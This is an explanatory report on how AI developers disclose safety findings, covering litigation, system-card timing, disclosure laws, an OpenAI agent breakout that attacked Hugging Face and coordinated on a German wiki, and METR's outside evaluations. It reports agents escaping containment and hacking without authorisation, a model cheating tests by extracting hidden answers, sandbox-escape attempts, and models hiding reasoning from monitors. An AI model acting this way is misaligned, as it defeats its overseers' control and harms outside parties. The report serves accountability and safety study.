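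Meta called the group's account a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues at its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, some of them on youth safety. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. If that rule applied to this family, it could justify deleting the recording, but it would not explain leaving an anonymous account of the boy's experience out of the report. The approvals show that Meta did not ban such research, but they do not show how many studies its lawyers narrowed before approval or how many Meta published.

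Gonzalez Rogers doubted that virtual-reality research was relevant to a trial about Facebook and Instagram. Her doubts had no bearing on whether Sattizahn was telling the truth.

School districts suing Meta also allege that it dropped research after an unfavorable result, Reuters reported in November 2025. They say people who gave up Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then cancelled further work. One employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping what they knew about cigarettes to themselves. Meta replied that it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. This could be true, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Checking whether Meta used a similar method in research with flattering results would help test its explanation.

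### How the Meta cases stood in late 2026

The states' trial against Meta in Oakland began on 18 August 2026 and lasted eight days. Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). It will pay $12 billion over ten years. The other $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar settlements and making similar changes (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal but raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

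The settlement left thousands of suits by individuals and school districts unresolved, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). At the end of October, Meta settled another case in Los Angeles during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

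Settlements pay people and can change products sooner than a verdict would, but they end the process that makes documents public. The states and Meta never went through a full trial, where the states would have had to prove that Meta hid what it knew and Meta would have had to answer the whole case in public.

### What court papers leave out

The four documents are in one respect better evidence than an interview with a former employee, because the researchers wrote them at the time, for one another and not for a court. Meta did not dispute their authenticity before Williams. They are still researchers' accounts of what lawyers said, so a researcher may have reported a cautious suggestion as an order.

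Meta's opponents also chose which documents to contest. One has the serial number 01392318, which suggests they had a lot of material to choose from. Like reporters, they had no reason to look for studies with awkward findings that passed review unchanged, so we can infer almost nothing from four damaging conversations about how often lawyers gave such advice.

Records like these exist only for companies that have been sued. A lawsuit requires an injured person or an interested government, and usually some idea of what went wrong. If lawyers hold a finding back successfully, nobody outside the company learns of it and nobody sues. Court files therefore probably overrepresent companies that failed to hold findings back, along with large companies that are worth suing.

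### Suits over chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their complaint said that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody had intervened. It also alleged that the company had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

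If the figure of 377 is right, OpenAI held a safety finding that no employee had written and perhaps none had read. A lawyer cannot soften the wording of an automatic flag, but a company can argue that storing a number in a database doesn't mean it knew what the number showed. Courts will have to decide how far to accept that argument, since AI companies collect far more of this data than their staff could read.

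Two months after the suit, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week. The lawsuit may have prompted the disclosure, or OpenAI may only just have developed a reliable way to count. Knowing when OpenAI first had such an estimate would help show which explanation is right.

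Families have also sued Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of those cases, including the best-known one, before a jury could examine what either company had known.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to reports of harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later, he sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

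The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested under strict control and constant oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored a sign, someone there had a finding and did nothing about it, but missing one would be a failure of monitoring rather than disclosure. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

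Bonta's most useful allegation for judging disclosure is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, about two thirds remained undisclosed. The higher figure supposedly comes from OpenAI itself, so the company could easily contradict it if it were wrong.

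The gap does not prove suppression, because some of the other incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. The severity and dates of each incident would show whether OpenAI took longest to disclose the embarrassing ones. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and instead gave them mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

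Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. Large companies often take longer than that to collect and review documents. Meta, for example, started handing over documents in January 2024 in the case the District had brought the previous October. But producing a list of incidents the company has already counted should take much less time than searching years of email.

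The state makes all these allegations "on information and belief". OpenAI had published its own account on 26 August, acknowledging that experimental models had broken through the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of its services.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to show that the attack was foreseeable. But the state's charge of deception rests on the assurances that OpenAI gave alongside those warnings. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might see publishing fewer warnings as the safest response, but could instead reduce the risk by cutting any reassurance that the company's test results do not support.

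## Release dates compared with what was known and what was due

Launch dates are public from the first day, unlike court records, which come out only when somebody sues. Most system cards are also dated, so anyone can calculate how long people used a model before its maker published its safety test results. Delays in disclosing incidents are harder to measure because outsiders rarely learn when somebody at the company first knew about them.

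### Launch dates and system cards

Early in 2025, OpenAI and Google each released a major product about three weeks before publishing its system card. In the table, the lag runs from the first day people outside the company could use the model.

| Model | First outside use | System card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
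| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
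| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Late September 2026 | Same week | Under 7 |

All the long lags are from 2025. In January 2026, California began requiring a report at launch, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had same-day cards before that, so the law can't fully explain the shorter lags. The sample of eleven well-known models is too small to rule out late cards for less prominent ones.

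OpenAI first offered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, only to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card when it extended the tool to cheaper plans, and said it had done its safety testing before the first release. The card was on time if the wider release counts as the launch.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three sets of broader commitments from 2023 and 2024 in which Google promised to report publicly on its advanced models. On 2 April a spokesperson told them that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming". Google also said that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

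That happened on 17 June, so by Google's reckoning the card came out 62 days early. But within a week of the launch, Google had opened the "experimental" model to anyone with a free account. Pasting a hospital letter into it carried about the same risk in early April as in June.

If Google had finished testing by 25 March, it spent the next 22 days writing and approving the model card. It published its favourable results on launch day, announcing that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The comparison is a little unfair, since benchmark scores need no security review, but critics found the card sparse when it arrived, which makes three weeks of security review hard to believe. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. The pledge was voluntary, so nobody could impose a penalty for breaking it. Google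 replied that it was honouring its commitments.

When a long report comes out on launch day, customers who use the model that day have no time to read it first. OpenAI disclosed Astra's hacking ability 16 days before the launch. But it waited until launch day to disclose that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

Readers also can't tell from a card published on launch day how long the company had known its contents. If the invented company had reported its 3% figure in such a card, the card's lag would be zero, even though the researcher had found the deleted logs five weeks earlier.

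### Deadlines in law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every covered developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A model is deployed when it is made available for outsiders to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law has no exemption for "experimental" releases, so Google could hardly use its 2025 explanation in California now.

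New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law more closely.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
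|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The same day or earlier | The public |
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's emergency services office; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's emergency services office |
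| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU code | Release on the European market | The same day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

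Only the first of these deadlines guarantees that the public will be told anything. The California incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the EU code requires a company to publish a summary of its report on a model only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The laws' strictest duties also apply only to disasters. Under SB 53, a large developer's launch report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Deleted log entries in 3% of runs would probably fall well short of that. The older version of the coding model, already on sale, would need no new report unless the company substantially changed it.

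SB 53 lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't list avoiding embarrassment as a reason to redact, but a lawyer could justify many cuts as protecting trade secrets. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

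SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The first prominent accusation under the law came about a month after it took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. No penalty seems to have followed. OpenAI published the model's system card on time, so the dispute was about whether it had followed its framework.

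### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that tested these rules began as an internal experiment at OpenAI. The timeline separates facts established by documents or public statements from inferences and anonymous statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki, a German programming wiki | The wiki's edit history |
| Late May | OpenAI teams see misaligned agent activity and raise no alarm | Press account of OpenAI's report |
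| 22 June | Posting stops abruptly | The wiki's edit history |
| By late June | OpenAI finds the agents on the wiki and cuts them off | Inference by outside researchers |
| 8–13 July | Agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's and METR's reports |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | Public statement |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI's report |
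| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | Public statement |
| "Weeks" before 4 September | OpenAI officials learn of the wiki and keep quiet | Two anonymous people |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Published documents |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra | Public launch |
| 4 September | Reuters and the outside researchers reveal the wiki | Published reports |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms it | Public statement |
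| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal sends OpenAI his questions | Published letter |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune (2026). An internal alert on 19 July pointed OpenAI towards its own agents. It admitted responsibility one day after finding the evidence. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was investigating it. OpenAI was deciding when to identify itself, and Hugging Face might well have identified it anyway. Its quick admission is therefore weaker evidence of candour than a disclosure nobody was expecting.

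On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first admission.

For an incident of this size, 36 days looks like ordinary care. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), evaluators worked through some 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files while OpenAI was still investigating. Their report covered only a period that OpenAI had chosen. Both reports also appeared eight days before Astra's launch, so anyone deciding whether to buy the new model could read them first.

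The weeks before the attack are more troubling. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* reports that OpenAI teams saw misaligned agent activity in late May but failed to raise the alarm. OpenAI (2026) conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios covered the admission under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

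Apparently nobody sent this finding to a committee or lawyer who could have held it up. About six weeks passed between the first signals and the attack. In that time, a warning to the people about to start the July experiments would have mattered more than publication. A publishing deadline would have helped only if it made somebody write the finding down. A staff member quoted by Time, and again in Senator Blumenthal's letter, said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. People who often see such incidents may stop thinking of them as findings.

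### What OpenAI knew about the wiki, and when

The wiki's edit history is public, so what the agents did is fairly clear. The software developer Simon Willison dates a surge of about 13,000 edits to the week beginning 16 June. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. Estimates of the total number of edits range from 15,000 to nearly 20,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

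Claims about what OpenAI knew in June are inferences. The outside researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, found signs that people connected with OpenAI had visited the site. They concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents there and shut them down.

Press accounts differ on when those visits happened. Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* reports that the agents stopped abruptly after the visits. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that broke the story, describes repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Visits just before 22 June would be good evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew in June, whereas later visits could have come from someone investigating in August. OpenAI employees may have visited at both times.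 The flurry in July counts somewhat against a deliberate shutdown, though it concerned a different topic and may have come from a separate experiment.

The two anonymous people who spoke to Reuters seemed to mean a later date than June. They said officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago", and by September, someone who meant June would more naturally have said "months". An engineer may have stopped the agents in June without any executive hearing about it until August.

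If OpenAI knew about the episode on 22 June, it confirmed it 75 days later. If it learned in early August, the delay was about a month. Either delay is longer than the 12 business days OpenAI has since allowed itself for cases needing a minor investigation, although it could have classed this one as complex.

The same dates can fit more than one motive. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, Reuters published its story on the 4th, and OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on the 5th. The Reuters story explains the timing of the confirmation better than the launch does, although the order also looks like deployment sequencing. Nothing Reuters attributes to its sources about the silence concerns Astra. Showing that OpenAI had waited for the launch would require a message or meeting note that mentioned it.

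OpenAI told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. This is a fair reason for leaving it out of that report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki elsewhere. Four people also told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

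People choosing Astra on launch day could read that it was harder to monitor than its predecessors. It emerged only the next day, too late for the earliest buyers, that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks coordinating on a stranger's wiki, which makes the difficulty of monitoring Astra more worrying. OpenAI might not have held back a welcome finding for as long. On 18 August, during the same crisis, it published a warning about Astra's hacking ability that also advertised the model. This counts against OpenAI if its officials knew of the wiki by then, but it is only one comparison, and the warning was more urgent for people defending computer systems.

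### Questions from Congress and Brussels

Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that, according to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. A refusal to answer a direct question is more telling than a gap in a timeline, but it isn't a false answer, and it doesn't establish what the company knew that day.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, wrote on 9 September and asked for answers by the 24th. He wanted lists of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and of the websites they had used. He also asked when OpenAI learned about those sites, why it had not disclosed the incidents, whether it had restricted METR's information, and when the board's safety committee had heard about the breaches.

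On 16 September OpenAI published the six incidents described earlier, along with its new reporting process. This partly met Blumenthal's request for a list. Fried and Sabin report that one incident concerned a message board that agents had set up inside OpenAI's own systems, and that in another, agents uploaded files to public hosting services in October and January. None of the six was the wiki incident, and they did not show when OpenAI learned about it.

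Volunteers had meanwhile been searching for more sites, and by 10 September they said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one. This is weak evidence that it hid the others, because the volunteers found only a handful of posts on most of the sites and could not tell which company's agents had written them.

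The most useful date may be when the European Commission received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had the report, but would not say when it arrived. Article 55 of the AI Act says only that incidents must be reported "without undue delay". The deadlines Nolan attributes to it, 15 days or two for the worst incidents, come from the code of practice. The Next Web points out that the code's categories cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither very well.

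If the episode counted as serious harm and OpenAI knew of it on 22 June, its report was due by 7 July, a day before the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack. If officials learned of it in August, a report in late August could have been on time. The Commission could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the date it received the report, which would give attackers no useful information. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began.

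American law probably did not require a report. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires injury, death or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack met that description, but the argument would be harder to make for the wiki.

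### Reviews that delayed the product

A company can delay a launch instead of publishing a finding late. OpenAI did this at least twice in 2026. In August it slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It also paused some other model work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model specifically over cybersecurity.

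A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The companies may have had different evidence about different models. In February, Anthropic had also softened its commitment to pause.

In the second case, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

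The safety review served its purpose here, since testers found a serious problem and the company shelved the model because of it. Customers never received the model, so it could not harm them and they had little need for a prompt, detailed report. Other developers could have used one, because the training method that made this model more deceptive might do the same to theirs. But a system card is due when a model launches, so a shelved model never has a due date for one.

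### Models that never launch

This gap is much wider for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's staff had run the Hugging Face experiments on several models, including one that METR's report calls a "highly-persistent internal model". SB 53 does not require a public report on such a model. The developer must periodically send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see it. From 2027, the state will publish annual summaries of incident reports, but these will be anonymised, so they won't help a hospital choose a supplier.

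Companies can also run internal models with weaker safeguards than they use for the public. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT customers, according to CyberScoop. A finding about an internal model may therefore describe a greater danger than anything in a system card. OpenAI says it will now apply its safety benchmarks to models it does not release.

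Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had no known effect outside the company, so the number is less damning than it sounds. Publishing a separate report on each incident would not be useful.

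A company can disclose such cases as a rate. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could pass only by escaping. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce 150 attempts, which a company could still report in one line. The system card is the obvious place to report the rate for a released model, but for an internal model the company would have to use another document, such as one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

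Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to monitors.

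That last claim is a safety finding, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources in a news article. It came without a rate, a test or the name of a model. The many sources may be right, but a reader can't tell whether the behaviour occurred in one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not from the model's own actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

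Some people Mills interviewed favour a middle course in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. It is unclear how the California law would treat this. If customers can send the model requests through a product, the developer has arguably deployed it and must issue a report. If the company's own staff use the model and sell the results, the developer probably hasn't deployed it, so a hospital could buy software written by a model that has no system card.

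Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced it was postponing the model's public launch and limiting how its own employees could use it. Dario Amodei wrote that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Without better safeguards, he said, the model was also more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He added that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It would also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train its successors.

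Anthropic told the public about a weakness before anyone outside could buy the model, and at some cost to itself. The warning is useful even though Amodei hoped other companies would follow and a pause can be good publicity for a company that sells itself on safety. But the announcement described the problem only in general terms. If the test results come out with the launch, as they usually do, the six-week delay also holds back the results, while some of Anthropic's staff keep using the model.

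## What outside evaluators saw and what they could publish

Some outsiders have read safety reports before the companies cut them. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has done so several times since 2025. An evaluator who has read the uncut text can tell the public whether the cuts changed the message, without revealing the removed text. Former employees rarely have both versions, and courts usually get them years later.

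Suppose the invented company's internal report puts the rate of deleted logs at 3%, and its public version calls the behaviour "uncommon". An evaluator who knows the figure can write that "uncommon" is fair or that it understates the problem. Readers then learn something useful even though the figure stays secret, but they have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and the evaluator's contract has to allow its publication. These contracts changed a lot between August 2025 and November 2026.

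### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the launch, and published its evaluation on launch day, after OpenAI had reviewed the text. METR's Lucas Sato later wrote, in reply to a question on an online forum, that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

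OpenAI's answers to the checklist had made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Some of the missing details therefore concerned evidence in OpenAI's favour, so their omission fits an ordinary worry about confidentiality better than an attempt to hide bad news. But without those details, readers could not judge whether METR's added confidence was justified.

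OpenAI still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) said the company's communications and legal staff had reviewed the report because METR had seen sensitive information. Both sides informally understood that the reviewers would look for confidential material and leave conclusions about safety alone, and METR said it had made no changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned against relying on the evaluation as robust oversight.

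OpenAI approved an unflattering report, which a press officer free to change it would probably have softened. METR had caught Sol cheating on its software tests more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol scored about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

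METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, and once Sol was on sale, other people could also test it. OpenAI's right to block conclusions mattered more for facts about internal models and incidents, which outsiders could not have discovered independently.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for inviting outside assessors, including validating the company's safety claims and protecting against blind spots. An evaluator can point out a blind spot privately, but validating a claim for the public is harder under these terms, because readers need to know that they would have heard about a negative result.

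### Anthropic's reports before the cuts

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to review it. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. It published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in late October, five months after Opus 4 was released.

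The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redacted passages that METR could read, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions and Anthropic's argument, but METR's main disagreement was about the tests. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

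METR's review came out on 12 March 2026, five weeks after the launch of Opus 4.6. METR acknowledged that its confidence came partly from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, so early customers' use supplied some of the evidence that it was safe. A review published that late can correct a company's argument, but not in time to help anyone decide whether to sign up on launch day.

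METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 people about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and in a survey of 16 each answer is worth about six percentage points. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

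METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests of the model. This was a failure of reasoning more than of disclosure. But the miscounted answer made the results look more reassuring, and an ordinary reader would probably not have caught it.

Anthropic revised both 2026 reports after METR commented on them. METR reviewed the original and revised versions of each, and told readers to rely on its review of the original. Other evaluators should do the same. If METR had published only a review of the corrected report, Anthropic would have received a more favorable review, and readers would not have learned about the miscounted answer.

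### Leaving without anyone noticing

Early in 2026 METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not yet have the means to make such a deployment very hard to stop.

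None of the four companies had the right to approve this report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and told them it was only giving notice. In return, METR let them redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and it noted a cut only if it judged the cut highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without a note.

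METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use. Until a company had approved any of that information, it could leave for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. A company could therefore read METR's opinion of it before deciding whether to stay.

Letting companies withdraw silently can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten companies join and four get harsh private reports. If two of those four leave, the public reads about eight companies, two of which did badly. The share with bad results has dropped from 40% to 25% without any redaction. In Dye's terms, a silent exit keeps readers from learning that the company had anything to disclose.

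This secrecy can also be unfair to companies that did nothing wrong. METR's website lists Amazon, along with the four companies in the report, as a partner in piloting risk assessments. That could easily refer to separate work, but readers who know that companies could withdraw silently may wonder whether Amazon did. METR could not clear Amazon without giving up the secrecy it offers to everyone.

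The possibility that a company could leave may have influenced the report on those that stayed. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with AI companies had affected the project's design and how hard it pushed back against redactions. In some cases, METR wrote, "we refrained from making an unflattering claim", explaining that such claims were hard to defend fully and had little bearing on its main findings.

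Those are good reasons to leave out a sentence, as long as they apply to praise too. METR did not say whether it also dropped flattering claims that were weak or irrelevant. If it kept those, its report would make the companies look better than its notes did. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a hospital choosing a supplier would want them. Still, few organisations admit in print to leaving things out, and METR stood by its conclusions.

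### What the company hands over

In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's report covered only a period that OpenAI had chosen, and Senator Blumenthal later asked whether the company had restricted METR's information. The public learned about the German wiki nine days after METR published. If METR had not seen the wiki posts, it could not have warned readers about them in a note about redactions, because an evaluator can only point out redactions in material it has read.

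A narrow scope is harder to detect than a redaction. Readers who see a black bar know that something is missing, but a report about the second week of July can look complete to someone who does not know what happened in June. Evaluators can help by stating who chose the period and what they asked for but did not get.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies had wanted strict control over publication (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

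The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. Two ideas were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Either might prevent leaks, but staff may say less with a colleague listening, and an evaluator limited to one company at a time would find it harder to notice that its practices are worse than a rival's.

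Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With firms new to the work, it reserved the right to check and approve their reports until they had become familiar with its models. According to OpenAI, its cuts usually concerned secret details, it had no wish to sign off on entire reports, and evaluators were free to tell readers about any large cuts.

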